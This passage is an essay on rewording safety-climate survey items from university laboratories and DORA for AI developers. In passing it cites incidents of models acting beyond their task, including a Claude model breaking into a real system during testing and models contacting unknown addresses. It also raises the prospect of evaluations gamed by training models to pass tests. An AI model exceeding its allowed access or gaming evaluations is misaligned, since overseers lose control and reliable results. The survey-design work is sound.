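In the combined category of human-subjects and computer laboratories, it explained 20% more of the variation in safety knowledge and 11% more in injuries. Most of this improvement came from the 61 people in computer laboratories, whose results are below. A negative correlation means people who rated the climate more highly reported fewer injuries, incidents or near misses.

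| Outcome in computer laboratories | Correlation with general items | Correlation with examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Compliance | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Participation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Injuries | −0.30 | −0.53 |
| Incidents | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| Near misses | −0.35 | −0.50 |

All six correlations became stronger, and the changes for knowledge, compliance and injuries were statistically significant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the share for injuries rose from 9% to 28%.

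Keiser and Payne suggest that chemists and biologists already know what counts as a risk because their training and daily work keep reminding them. Someone in a computer laboratory may not know what an item about risk refers to without an example. The two versions correlated less closely in the combined type (0.66) than in the biological and chemical types (0.80 to 0.86), so the examples seem to have changed people's answers more in the combined type. But Keiser and Payne didn't ask anyone whether the examples made the items clearer.

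If the explanation is right, survey questions for office workers at an AI developer should name the hazards.

### How far to trust the computer-laboratory result

A sample of 61 leaves a lot of room for chance. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r* is to convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 / √(*n* − 3)

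For a correlation of 0.53 and 61 people, *z* is 0.59 and its standard error is 0.13. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.69. The correlation with injuries is negative, so it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.32, about the same as for the general items, to −0.69. The interval for the general items is wider, from −0.51 to −0.05. The overlap between the two intervals doesn't show that the versions performed equally well, because the same people answered both. The researchers used a test designed for that situation, which gave a p-value of 0.02.

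The formula also works best when both measures are roughly bell-shaped, and injury counts are far from bell-shaped. People in the combined type reported an average of 0.15 injuries, or about 19 injuries among 126 people. The spread of their answers implies that at least one person reported three or more. A correlation that depends on so few injuries can change a lot if one respondent with several injuries is left out.

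The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Keiser and Payne compared the two versions on six outcomes in each of the five types, then did the same for human-subjects and computer laboratories separately, which makes 42 comparisons. If the examples had no effect, about two of the 42 would still be expected to reach significance at the usual 5% level, but six did. One was the drop in biological laboratories, and the other five came from the combined type or its computer half, so they partly repeat one another. A strict correction for 42 comparisons would require a p-value of about 0.001, and the smallest was 0.004. That correction is overly strict when the outcomes are related, as these are, and the fact that all six correlations in computer laboratories changed in the same direction is somewhat reassuring. But in human-subjects laboratories, where people also face few physical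 dangers, neither version had any noticeable correlation with injuries.

All the outcomes were self-reported, because the university did not allow the researchers to link answers to accident records or even to identify which laboratory a respondent worked in. The researchers argue that a respondent's general mood should affect both versions equally, so comparing them is still fair. This is mostly convincing, but the examples may also have reminded people of past injuries. Someone who once fell off a stepladder might give a lower rating to an item that mentions stepladders. The correlation with past injuries would then rise, even if the item had become no better at measuring the climate or predicting future accidents.

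Even a much larger study with the same result would not show whether an item that names stolen weights or an escaped agent would predict incidents involving either. For the equipment item, the examples for human-subjects and computer laboratories were wiring, extension cords, computers, stepladders, copiers, microwaves, furniture and office supplies. The study therefore suggests only that naming office hazards may help to predict who gets hurt in an office.

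The study also found that people in different types of laboratory gave different answers even when they perceived the same climate. This happened with both versions, so adding examples did not fix the problem. If this is also true at an AI developer, a security team that scores 3.9 may not have a better climate than an evaluation team that scores 3.6.

### Evidence from truck drivers and other industries

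A study of truck drivers provides stronger support for specific items. In *Development and validation of safety climate scales for lone workers*, Huang, Zohar and colleagues (2013) compared generic items with items written for the trucking industry. Both were predictive, but the trucking items predicted better. Keiser and Payne report that the trucking items explained an additional 6 to 11% of the variation in driving behaviour and incidents.

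The two studies made their items specific in different ways, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The university study made each specific item by attaching a list to a general one. The trucking study introduced new subjects, including limits on deliveries and whether supervisors disapproved of drivers using mobile phones. One trucking item, quoted in *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018), reads "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety." Drivers face this conflict every week, and attaching a list of truck parts to an item about equipment would not have revealed it.

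If that reading is right, a designer at an AI developer should look for conflicts and decisions that reveal the company's priorities, instead of adding "such as GPUs and model weights" to old items. The trucking item needs little change and could read "Senior management cares more about launch dates than about finishing safety checks." Keiser and Payne also mention that long lists add a lot of text, which may lead people to read the items less carefully.

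Jiang and colleagues combined 120 samples from many industries, covering 81,213 people. Of these samples, 84 used general scales and 36 used industry-specific ones. The researchers expected general scales to best predict outcomes that are much the same in any industry, such as broken bones, and industry-specific scales to best predict outcomes that vary by industry, such as following the rules. Following the rules means different things in a dental surgery and a paper mill, for example. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error.

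| Outcome | General scales | Industry-specific scales |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Perceived risk | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| Accidents and injuries | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Errors, near misses and other events | −0.32 | −0.09 |

The difference for accidents and injuries disappeared once the researchers accounted for how dangerous each industry was and whether the accidents came before or after the survey. The other three differences remained. The most relevant to an AI developer is that general scales were much better at predicting errors and near misses, the outcomes it would most want to predict.

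It would be unwise to rely heavily on that result, because it rests on 13 samples for general scales and 9 for specific ones, and the two kinds of scale were mostly used in different workplaces. A scale also counted as industry-specific if it gave any hint of its setting, so an item that mentioned "your health care setting" counted along with one about washing hands after every patient. Still, the result is a good reason not to replace every general item with a specific one.

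*The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2017) provides 30 general items, narrowed down from 1,504 in 62 published questionnaires and grouped under seven headings such as leader commitment, training and communication. The nine items in the university study come from an earlier version of the same work. Work groups with higher scores on the 30 items had fewer incidents in their organisation's own records, both before and after the survey. This is better evidence than any of the university laboratory surveys provides, though it comes from workplaces where employees themselves could get hurt.

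The full measure also has an eight-item short form, and work groups' scores on the two correlate at 0.99. That correlation is slightly inflated because the full measure includes the same eight items. A designer could use these items almost unchanged, so that the survey has some established questions alongside the new ones. An introduction would need to explain that "safety" means preventing serious harm to anyone, inside or outside the company, from the models it trains and tests. One item is about whether the supervisor emphasises "workplace safety", which an AI researcher would probably take to mean precautions such as fire drills, so the word "workplace" should go. Six of the eight mention the supervisor, so a careful team in a reckless company could score well. None of this has been tried at an AI developer, and changing what "safety" refers to may weaken the link between scores and incidents,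 even if the other wording stays the same.

### How far the two workplaces are alike

Research groups at universities and at AI developers have a good deal of independence, and much of their work is too new for written rules to cover. A group that gives a model a new tool, or lets it run for much longer than before, is in roughly the same position as the Texas Tech students who made a larger batch of a compound. The group has experience with something similar and can easily assume that the new case will behave the same way.

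Junior staff in both places also depend on senior researchers, who teach them the work and can help or harm their careers. In the University of Cincinnati survey reported in *From Survey to Action*, 46% of respondents who answered the question about training for their particular laboratory had received it one-to-one from a faculty member, and only 11% from a co-worker. Senior researchers who train people this way also pass on their bad habits. Items about the leader and about asking for help are therefore good candidates for an AI developer.

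The managers above that leader differ more between universities and AI companies. At Texas Tech, the safety office could not close a laboratory, and the professors were hard to overrule. Executives at an AI company can stop a training run or reassign a whole group, so their priorities affect daily work more than a university president's do. Huang and colleagues measured the company's safety climate separately from that of the driver's own group. An AI developer would need to do the same, because a researcher's team leader may be more patient than the chief executive.

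The most serious difference between university laboratories and AI developers is who is in danger. A chemist answering a question about safety is usually thinking of their own safety. An AI developer's mistakes mostly endanger outsiders, so its staff have less personal reason to care about the answer. Most of the evidence that safety climate matters comes from workplaces where employees were protecting themselves, and nobody knows how much of it would apply to AI developers.

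Health care is a closer comparison in this respect, because hospital staff answer questions about patient safety. Jiang and colleagues quote an item on whether staff have adequate resources "to provide safe patient care". Like that item, the reworded items for an AI developer should specify who needs protection wherever the reader might otherwise think of the staff.

### A verdict on each theme

The verdicts in the table are reasoned judgements, not findings. No one has given the reworded items to staff at an AI developer, and some will probably be confusing or useless. "Research lead" means whoever sets the respondent's day-to-day priorities. A "run" is one session of training or testing a model.

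| Theme | Original item | Verdict | Reworded item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's commitment | Whether the professor supports taking time for safety tasks | Reword | "My research lead gives us time to finish safety checks, even when results are due." |
| Asking for help | "I feel comfortable asking for help or oversight when planning my work" | Keep | – |
| Training on the specific hazard | Whether the laboratory offered specific training when the respondent started | Reword | "Before I first launched a run in which a model could use tools, someone showed me how to stop it." |
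| Written procedures | Whether the laboratory uses standard operating procedures | Reword | "My team's written procedure for setting up an evaluation matches what we actually do." |
| Audits | Whether safety audits are helpful | Reword | "The last time a reviewer found a problem in my team's work, we fixed it." |
| Near misses | Whether the laboratory documents near misses | Reword | "When my team has a near miss, we write an account that other teams can read." |
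| Equipment checks | "Equipment in my lab is checked to make sure it is free of faults" | Reword | "Before each run, someone tests whether the model can reach systems outside the test environment." |
| Protective equipment | "I am provided the appropriate personal protective equipment in my work" | Drop | – |
| Working alone | Whether people work alone in the laboratory every day | Reword | "When our runs continue overnight, someone with the authority to stop them is on call." |
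| Long hours | How many hours a week the respondent spends in the laboratory | Drop | – |
| Overall safety | Whether the laboratory is safe | Drop | – |

When Beus and colleagues chose their general items, they discarded those that asked about the respondent instead of the group, about personal beliefs instead of actual conditions, or about how hazardous the job was. They also discarded items that combined two ideas, such as whether managers know about problems and act on them quickly. The reworded items mostly follow these rules, but two in the table ask about the respondent's own comfort or training because colleagues can't see either.

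The leadership questions come first because so much of the laboratory work depends on leadership. To answer "My supervisor is committed to safety", staff have to judge the supervisor's character, and at an AI company they may take it as a question about the supervisor's opinions on the future of AI. Staff can more easily answer from experience if the item asks whether their supervisor gives them time for safety work. Time is also what a leader under pressure is most likely to withhold, and *From Survey to Action* points out that universities have often added safety duties without reducing anyone's other work.

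The item about asking for help can stay as it is. It doesn't mention chemistry, and a junior engineer embarrassed to ask whether a test environment is sealed is in much the same position as a student embarrassed to ask about a larger batch. "Help or oversight" is arguably two ideas, but splitting them would add an item for little gain.

The question about training was ambiguous even in its original setting. The Cincinnati researchers meant training for the respondent's own laboratory, but 48 people described the university's general online courses, and the researchers had to exclude their answers. At an AI developer, people who had clicked through a slideshow on information security would probably answer a question about "specific training" the same way. The reworded item describes one thing that somebody either did or didn't do. Only people who launch such runs should see it.

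Most laboratories say they have written procedures, so asking whether they exist would show little difference between teams. At an AI developer, where engineers may rebuild their tools every few months, accurate procedures are likely to be rarer than written ones. The chemical engineers' question about a safety review for new or modified experiments is also worth including, perhaps as "When we change a test environment, someone who did not make the change reviews it." Such a review might catch a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and its contractor.

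Asking whether audits are helpful measures how people feel about auditors, which can be worth knowing. Three separate groups audited Cincinnati's laboratories, and respondents wanted the groups to be more consistent and to leave written reports. But at Texas Tech, inspectors found the violations and often nothing changed. The reworded question is about what happened after a reviewer found a problem, and a company can compare the answers with its own list of open problems. The question needs an extra option for teams in which no reviewer has found anything.

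The near-miss question has a different weakness because AI developers record almost everything automatically. An engineer could truthfully say that the team "documents" near misses even if no one has ever opened the logs. The new wording specifies an account that other teams can read. Such an account might have alerted OpenAI's incident leaders to the agents' message board.

Respondents would also need a definition. *From Survey to Action* quotes a broad definition from the US workplace safety agency that includes unsafe conditions as well as events such as a worker bypassing a machine guard. An AI version could give the example of a test environment mistakenly left connected to the internet, where the model happened to do no harm. Without an example, many people would count only the occasions that frightened them.

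The reworded equipment item is about whether the test environment works, because that is what contains the danger in a dangerous evaluation. A literal translation would have asked AI researchers about inspecting extension cords. The wording is "tests" because someone who only reads the settings, or the instructions given to the model, may just confirm what everybody already believes. This item probably deserves a place in the questionnaire more than any other, because the failure it describes has already happened several times.

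The item about protective equipment should not be reworded to ask about filters and monitoring software, because a few engineers switch these on for everybody, whereas each laboratory researcher puts on their own goggles. Most staff would not know whether a filter was running, so the developer has to check this in system records rather than ask in a survey. Technicians in data centres do need protective equipment, but questions about it belong in an ordinary workplace safety survey.

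Working alone is dangerous in a chemistry laboratory because nobody else is there to help if a fire starts. A programmer working alone doesn't face that danger, but a model left running overnight unmonitored can cause trouble that a colleague would have noticed and stopped. The new item therefore covers both whether someone is on call and whether that person has the authority to act without first getting approval from managers. This breaks the rule about one idea per item, but neither condition is much use without the other.

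An adapted survey should leave out the question about weekly hours. Hours describe the job rather than the priority anyone gives to safety, and at Cincinnati they were unrelated to whether people felt safe. Tiredness may well cause mistakes at AI developers, but a company can study it using rotas and the times when people approve changes.

"My laboratory is safe" is the easiest item to drop, even though nearly every survey asks it in some form. When 96% of people agree, as at Cincinnati, the item hardly distinguishes between respondents. Its correlation with a yes-or-no outcome that affects half of them would be only about 0.20, even if everyone who disagreed were affected. The item would also be ambiguous at an AI developer, where "safe" could refer to the staff, the users or the rest of the world. A company that wants to study overconfidence could ask how likely its work is to harm someone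 outside the company in the next year, but it should keep the answer out of the climate score because a more worried team may just be better informed.

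## Choosing and rewording the DORA questions

AI researchers can understand the six DORA statements, such as "new ideas are welcomed", as easily as web developers can. But staff at a dangerous company could truthfully agree with all six. A survey designer can test each statement by imagining such a company and working out why its staff would agree, then reword it until they couldn't truthfully do so.

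The verdicts below are for a questionnaire about safety. As with the laboratory items, they are judgements that nobody has tested.

| Original statement | Verdict | New item for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| On my team, information is actively sought | Reword | "Before a risky run, my team asks other teams about problems they have seen." |
| Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news | Keep, and add an item | "When someone raises a safety concern, a person with the power to act on it replies with a decision." |
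| On my team, responsibilities are shared | Reword | "Anyone on my team can pause a run that looks unsafe without asking permission first." |
| On my team, cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded | Drop, and add an item | "Evaluators can report a bad result without the agreement of the people who built the model." |
| On my team, failures are treated primarily as opportunities to improve the system | Reword | "After a failure, we check whether other models or systems have the same problem." |
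| On my team, new ideas are welcomed | Reword | "When a model does something we cannot explain, someone gets time to find out why." |

### Seeking information that not everyone may see

The statement about seeking information should distinguish teams that look for problems from teams that wait for an alert. Westrum (2016), in *Getting information flow*, a talk at a Canadian transport safety conference, describes a case where nobody looked. British scientists in Antarctica found that the ozone layer was thinning, but an American satellite built to measure ozone seemed to show nothing unusual. The satellite was working properly, but a computer on the ground had been discarding the abnormal readings. The Americans rechecked them only when the British scientists reported their finding, which they had kept quiet for three years for fear of looking stupid.

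But a team can seek plenty of information and still miss what matters for safety. A team might read every new paper, study its rivals' models and check its own benchmark scores hourly, but never ask the security staff whether its test environment has leaked before. Its members would probably all give this statement a 7.

Access limits can cause the opposite error. A company may have good reasons to tell very few people how it stores its weights, and staff who are often denied access to files may give it a low score because it is careful. Westrum's theory requires only that information reach the people who need it. In DORA's summary of his work, good information answers the receiver's questions, arrives in time and comes in a form the receiver can use. A security engineer can meet all three conditions by replying "don't use that server tonight" without explaining why.

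The reworded item is therefore about asking other teams, which staff can do without seeing restricted details. Asking directly can also bring out what only the other team knows. In experiments by the psychologist Gerold Stasser, which Westrum describes, people tended to discuss what they all already knew and not mention what only one of them knew. Respondents would need a definition of "risky run", such as any run in which a model can use tools.

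### Messengers who get no answer

The statement about messengers is the most useful of the six for safety and should keep its exact wording. It matches a promise that some companies already make. For example, xAI's safety framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, lets employees report noncompliance anonymously "with protections from retaliation". If xAI kept that promise, its staff could truthfully give the statement a 7 even if nobody read their reports.

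Neglect of this kind is typical of Westrum's bureaucratic organisation. Before the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the Japanese expert Kunihiko Shimazaki warned that an earthquake could cause a tsunami about 50 feet high, but the seawall was 17 feet high. According to Westrum, the official committees largely ignored him and edited his opinions out of their reports. The tsunami that struck was 40 feet high. Westrum doesn't mention anyone punishing Shimazaki, so a committee member filling in the survey might have seen no reason to give a low answer.

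The statement can also get a high score because nobody brings any bad news. Westrum describes a study of the US Army in which commanders had to provide more training than they had time for. They couldn't change the requirements, so they did some of the training and lied about the rest, and the top commanders didn't know. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if its release checklist had more checks than the reviewers could finish and they ticked every box anyway. Management would then hear no bad news and have nobody to punish.

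The added item is about whether someone replies with a decision. It includes the words "the power to act" because a sympathetic colleague who can't change anything can't help much. Staff can also recognise a decision, even a refusal, more easily than they can judge whether anyone "took the concern seriously". The item needs an extra answer option for people who don't know of any concern. It still can't distinguish a good decision from a bad one. When an alert came in June, OpenAI's on-call staff responded with a decision to let the run continue.

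### Shared responsibility and the power to stop

DORA describes quality, reliability and security as "everyone's job". It recommends that developers help maintain their code after release, partly because more people can then notice mistakes. If respondents agree that responsibilities are shared, this suggests that people don't dismiss a problem as another department's business.

Even so, everyone may be responsible for noticing a problem while nobody is responsible for acting on it. In 1992, American military aircraft had a near miss over Iraq. Army and Air Force personnel discussed it in a bar they shared, but nobody phoned to report it. Westrum asks, "whose job was it, anyway?" In the next such encounter, in 1994, two Black Hawk helicopters were shot down and 26 people died.

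Suppose a contractor builds a test environment for an AI developer, the developer's infrastructure engineers connect it to the network, and its evaluators start the model. All three groups consider the run's safety a shared responsibility. At two in the morning, an evaluator sees the model contacting an address she doesn't recognise. She messages the other two groups and waits for a reply, because she isn't allowed to stop the shared run on her own. All three groups could give the original statement a 7, but the evaluator would have to disagree with the reworded one.

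The new item is about pausing a run because a team can usually resume one, although its chips may sit idle in the meantime. A named person should decide whether to resume, and the company can set this out in written rules. Another of Westrum's stories shows why it helps to name someone. Jack Broughton commanded a squadron of fighter aircraft with a faulty ejection seat that had killed 13 pilots. He refused to fly the planes unless a three-star general took personal responsibility for the next death. The general gave in and the seat was changed. Broughton risked his job by refusing, and a company shouldn't rely on having someone willing to do the same.

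### Evaluators who get on too well with builders

DORA recommends, with good reason, teams that include developers, quality engineers, operations staff and security staff. Technicians building the Hubble telescope made changes without clearing them with the engineers, and Westrum puts the cost of the repair at about $3 billion. Evaluators who never speak to the people building a model could similarly test an outdated version, or not know that the model has a new tool.

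However, evaluators also have to report results that the builders won't like. A company might seat its evaluators with the launch team, give everyone the same launch bonus and praise evaluators who "help get the model over the line". The builders might then learn the tests in detail and train the model to pass them. The company would be encouraging and rewarding cross-functional collaboration, but its test results would no longer be very reliable, and an evaluator who wanted to delay the launch would look uncooperative. By contrast, *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers.

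Strong agreement with the collaboration statement could therefore be a good or bad sign, so the statement is unsuitable for a safety score. The reworded item about asking other teams already covers the most useful part of collaboration.

The new item on independence is based on a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that a company be allowed to correct factual errors in an outside audit but not unduly influence its conclusions. Evaluators inside a company could likewise ask builders how they trained the model and correct any mistakes the builders find in a test, but they would not need the builders' consent to report a bad result. Only people who build or evaluate models should see this item.

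### Fixing more than the failed test

The statement about failures is a reasonable test for blame. An engineer who expects blame may repair a misconfigured server and tell nobody. DORA recommends blameless postmortems, in which staff look for the causes of an incident without looking for a culprit, and making it safe for people to "take smart risks and fail".

That advice suits failures a team can recover from. If an update slows down a website, the team can restore the old version and learn from the mistake. A company can also learn from the theft of its model weights, but the thief will still have them. Staff might reasonably object to calling such a theft an opportunity. A company proud of learning from failures may also put too little effort into preventing the ones it can't reverse.

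Another weakness is that a company can "improve the system" very narrowly. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 30 of 100 test conversations. After engineers train it on those 30, it fails in only 2 when they repeat the test, but it still fails in 25 of 100 new conversations on the same topics. The team could still sincerely say that it had treated the failure as an opportunity to improve.

Westrum would call this a local fix. He contrasts it with a global fix, as in aviation, where a structural problem in one aircraft often leads to checks on others of the same type. When the destroyer USS Benfold had a dangerous fuel leak, its crew suggested fixing the problem across the whole squadron, although some other captains thought this unnecessary. He also describes research in hospitals where staff worked around problems without the rest of the hospital taking note. Channels for reporting the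 problems were missing, hard to see or too slow.

The reworded item is therefore about looking for the same problem elsewhere. After discovering that a Claude model had broken into a real system, Anthropic searched its old test records for similar incidents, although its first search missed one. Evaluators could also get a more specific item, such as "After we fix a failed test, we retest the model on cases that were not used in the fix."

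### New ideas in a workplace full of them

Nearly everyone at an AI developer would probably agree that new ideas are welcomed, so answers to this statement might show little difference between teams. A team could also score well for the behaviour that creates a hazard. Westrum studied China Lake, an American naval research base in the desert that he considered highly generative. Its staff had unusual freedom to develop their own ideas and could divert money from routine projects to more creative ones. Managers supported work far outside the base's official purpose, including a submarine programme.

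Westrum tells this as a success story, and the base did produce the Sidewinder missile. At an AI developer, the same freedom could lead to an unapproved training run, or to someone giving an agent a new tool out of curiosity. Westrum also cites research on heart surgery teams as strong support for the generative model. Teams that encouraged information flow were more successful at introducing a new technique, but this finding doesn't show whether more patients survived.

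His main concern was what organisations do with information "that suggests anomaly". In his 2016 talk he argued that they tend to focus on what is normal and well known and leave aside what is unusual or problematic. The reworded item applies this to a model's unexplained behaviour. It mentions time because a busy team can be interested in a strange result and still never look into it.

This version no longer covers suggestions from staff. A designer who wants to include suggestions could use "New ideas for making our work safer get tried", which is closer to the original.

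### A good team in a reckless company

Five of the six original statements begin with "On my team". The other, about messengers, leaves respondents to decide whether it concerns their colleagues, their manager or the chief executive. In DORA's 2025 survey, a team meant the people someone works with day to day on the same application or service, even if they report to different managers. At an AI developer, that could be a dozen people who test whether models would help someone build a biological weapon but don't decide whether to release them.

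Suppose they find that it would help, discuss this openly and write a frank report. Senior managers read the report and release the model on schedule. The team could still score 6.5 out of 7. If every other team did the same, the company's average would be 6.5, although none of the statements was about the decision to release.

*Unsafe at any AUC* points out that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. When a component does fail, as a rubber seal did on the space shuttle Challenger, the deeper cause can lie in the organisation. Some people scattered across NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from the seal, but nobody put that knowledge to use in time. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part and judges the whole organisation by the result. DORA lists focusing on local team cultures and ignoring the wider organisation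 as a common pitfall.

One remedy is to begin the statements with "In my organization", as DORA did in its 2023 survey. But at a company with thousands of employees, the answers would mix people's experience of their own team with the company's reputation, because most of them know the executives mainly from announcements and gossip.

A better option would be to add an item about something staff can observe, such as "When my team reports a serious risk, we find out what senior management decided." Disagreement would show that teams report risks without hearing what was decided, though agreement would not show that the decision was right. The designer could also include the messenger statement twice, beginning once with "On my team" and once with "At this company". If staff give the first version a 6 and the second a 3, the board should look for the problem above the team level.

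Contractors may be unsure which team they belong to. The 2023 survey had an item for contractors on whether they were "embedded" in the team they worked with. An AI developer should include a similar item, since a contractor built the test environments in the Claude incidents.

### Success measured by quick repair

Much of the evidence for the six statements concerns software delivery performance, and the questions used to measure it are written for bad changes that somebody can fix. DORA's question on recovery time concerns changes that need "a hotfix, rollback, fix forward, or patch". A rollback restores the previous version of the software, and the other remedies repair the faulty one. The possible answers range from less than an hour to more than six months, and none covers damage that nobody can repair. Another question is about how much programmers rely on undoing their changes, and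 the strongest answer is that this ability is "fundamental to how I make changes".

This is reasonable for most software. A team that can undo a mistake in ten minutes can try things with little risk, and an open, experimental culture may help it release useful changes often. The same willingness could do harm where mistakes are permanent. DORA's delivery measures can't show whether it does, because they don't separate reversible failures from irreversible ones.

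For example, suppose two companies each make 500 changes a year, of which 25 fail, so both have a change failure rate of 5%. At one company, all 25 failures briefly slow down the service. At the other, 24 have that effect, and one exposes the weights of an unreleased model. If engineers at the second company end the exposure within an hour, they can report an excellent recovery time even though someone has already copied the weights.

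Other dangers don't enter these figures, because DORA counts only changes to live systems and releases to users. Brundage and colleagues note that a model can cause harm even if it is never part of a product available to outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, may not have affected anyone's change failure rate.

DORA's evidence is therefore most relevant to the parts of an AI developer that run chat services, billing and internal tools. The case for using the statements with teams that work on training, evaluations and the security of model weights depends largely on Westrum's theory.

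DORA's Core Model also has items on whether a senior manager or an external body must approve significant changes. A survey designer could adapt them for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights. Respondents' agreement would show that the step needs approval, but not whether the approver ever refuses.

### Reasons to leave the statements alone

Despite these problems, there is a good case for using the six statements unchanged. AI developers are software organisations, and many of their failures in 2026 were ordinary software failures. Staff can answer the statements in a minute or two, and none mentions a technology that will be out of date next year. Because the wording is public, outsiders would also notice if a company softened a statement after getting an embarrassing score on it.

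The statements also give staff an easy way to start talking about their workplace. Open Practice Library's *Westrums Cultural Typology Assessment*, a guide for practitioners, says the typology oversimplifies culture but recommends it for assessing an organisation's current culture and finding what it could improve.

Developers can compare their results with published ones, the most relevant of which is about security. DORA (2022) found that the biggest predictor of an organisation's application security practices was cultural rather than technical. Organisations with high-trust, low-blame cultures were significantly more likely to adopt emerging security practices, which AI developers depend on to protect their weights. However, the finding is only about adopting practices, and a company that adopts the latest ones can still have its weights stolen.

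The largest published figure is less useful. According to DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023), teams with generative cultures have 30% higher organisational performance. That year's measure of organisational performance included profitability, market share and growth in the number of customers. A company could do well on these for years while taking serious risks with its models. The survey also used the "In my organization" wording, so a company that asks about "my team" can't directly compare its results with the 30% figure. It can make fairer comparisons between its own teams, or between years, if it keeps the wording the same.

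### What a change of wording costs

DORA allows minor changes, which surely include replacing "team" with "research group". Replacing a statement about shared responsibilities with one about pausing runs goes beyond that, and the evidence for the original scale would not apply to an average that includes the new statement.

Rewording statements also makes comparisons over time unreliable. Suppose a company scores 5.2 on the original six statements, rewords two of them, and scores 4.9 the following year. If the four unchanged statements average 5.3 in both years, the average for the other two must have fallen from 5.0 to 4.1, which accounts for the whole drop. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the company got worse or the new wording is harder to agree with.

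The new items may not measure the same thing either. A company might let anyone pause a run but also let builders pressure evaluators. Until someone tests whether the answers vary together, the company should report each new item separately.

A company with room for both sets can put the original six items first, presenting and averaging them as DORA does, and then add the new items on the same seven-point scale. If the new items came first, a question about unsafe runs could change how someone answers "new ideas are welcomed". The six new items in the table, the item on senior management's decisions and the company-level version of the messenger statement would bring the total to 14.

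If there is room for only one set, the choice depends on what the company wants to know. The original six items have better evidence behind them for teams that run ordinary software services. The new items are untested, but they are the better choice for assessing danger to people outside the company, because staff at a reckless company would find it harder to agree with them truthfully.

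## Writing questions for hazards that neither source covers

The reworded laboratory and DORA items address six of the seven hazards, at least in part, and miss the seventh entirely.

| Hazard | What the existing items cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on outsiders | Whether someone tests if a model can leave the test environment | Whether anyone looks for harm outside the company |
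| Models act during training and testing | Testing the environment, knowing how to stop a run, being free to pause it | What happens once a model has acted outside its task |
| Good test results can mislead | Retesting after a fix, time to investigate strange behaviour | Whether anyone doubts a good score |
| Companies decide on releases under competition | Time for checks, senior management's priorities, the builders' influence over bad results | Whether a launch ever waits, and whether the launch team can hold up a report |
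| Security restricts what people may know | Whether someone with the power to act answers a concern | Whether staff can find a person who may hear it |
| Agents do much of the work and answer no survey | Nothing | Whether people have time to check agents' work |
| Some failures cannot be undone | Whether significant changes need approval | Whether a second person looks at the step first |

The gap is widest for agents because the people who wrote the older questions had no agents to supervise. Agents, models' behaviour during runs, misleading results and pressure on releases each need two or three new items. One extra item each is probably enough for the remaining three hazards.

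### Rules for a usable item

An item should contain one idea. Giesler and Fabry (2026), in *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?*, advise writers to avoid conjunctions, conditional statements and negations where they can. The word "and" is the most common sign that an item contains two ideas. If an item reads "We log and review what agents do", someone whose team logs everything and reviews nothing has no truthful answer. *Development of the PRE-HIT instrument* describes how a questionnaire about patients and health technology was cut from 98 draft items to 53 by removing those that were long, complicated or contained two ideas. Anyone writing items for an AI developer should expect to cut a similar share. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, recommend starting with three or four times as many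 items as the final questionnaire will have.

The respondent must also have seen what the item describes. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) lists five requirements for a good item, one of which is that everyone who gets the question has access to the information needed to answer it. The company can show each item only to people in the relevant jobs and let them decline to judge. The survey used in *Perceptions of Research Integrity Climate in Hungarian Universities*, for example, has a five-point scale and a sixth option, "No basis for judging". If half the engineers who launch overnight runs chose that option for an item about on-call cover, the company would learn that they don't know enough about the cover to judge it.

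Items about behaviour are less likely to mislead than items about beliefs, because few people will disagree with "My team values careful testing", whatever the team does. According to Stefana and colleagues, agree-or-disagree statements suit attitudes and beliefs, while questions suit facts and behaviour. They also recommend considering whether to give a time frame, which matters here because someone asked what "usually" happens may describe what ought to happen.

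Finally, like the DORA statements, new items must be ones that an honest member of a careless team would have to disagree with. To achieve this, writers sometimes use wording so strong that honest people on careful teams would have to disagree too, such as "We never release a model with an unresolved risk". The answers then wouldn't separate the two kinds of team.

### Repairing a bad draft

Almost anyone at any AI developer could agree with a first draft such as "If a model does not behave safely, my company always takes it seriously and responds appropriately."

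The draft contains two ideas, because a company can take a problem seriously and still respond badly. A version that covers only the response would be "If a model does not behave safely, my company always responds appropriately."

Most employees can't see how the whole company responds, but an engineer can see what happens to her own team's runs. The next version is therefore "If a model does not behave safely in one of our runs, my team always responds appropriately."

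The words "safely" and "appropriately" still require respondents to give an opinion. Replacing them with actions changes the item to "If a model acts outside its task in one of our runs, my team always stops the run." Respondents will need an example of acting outside the task, such as a model using a password it happened to find.

Members of a careless team could truthfully agree with the item even if the team stopped a run, couldn't work out what the model was doing, and restarted it anyway because the results were due. They would have to disagree with "If a model acts outside its task, my team keeps the run stopped until someone has explained the behaviour." This version also drops "always", because a careful team that had slipped once would have to disagree with an item that included it.

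The item still contains an "if", so someone who has never seen a model act outside its task can only guess what the team would do. Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026) had the same difficulty when they studied data management in 19 university laboratories for *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*. They first asked people whether their laboratory had a data management plan, and only those who said yes got further questions, such as "Have you seen the data management plan/policy put into practice?" An AI developer could first ask, "In the past three months, have you seen a model act outside its task during a run?" Those who say yes would then see the finished item: "The last time this happened, the run stayed stopped until someone had explained the behaviour."

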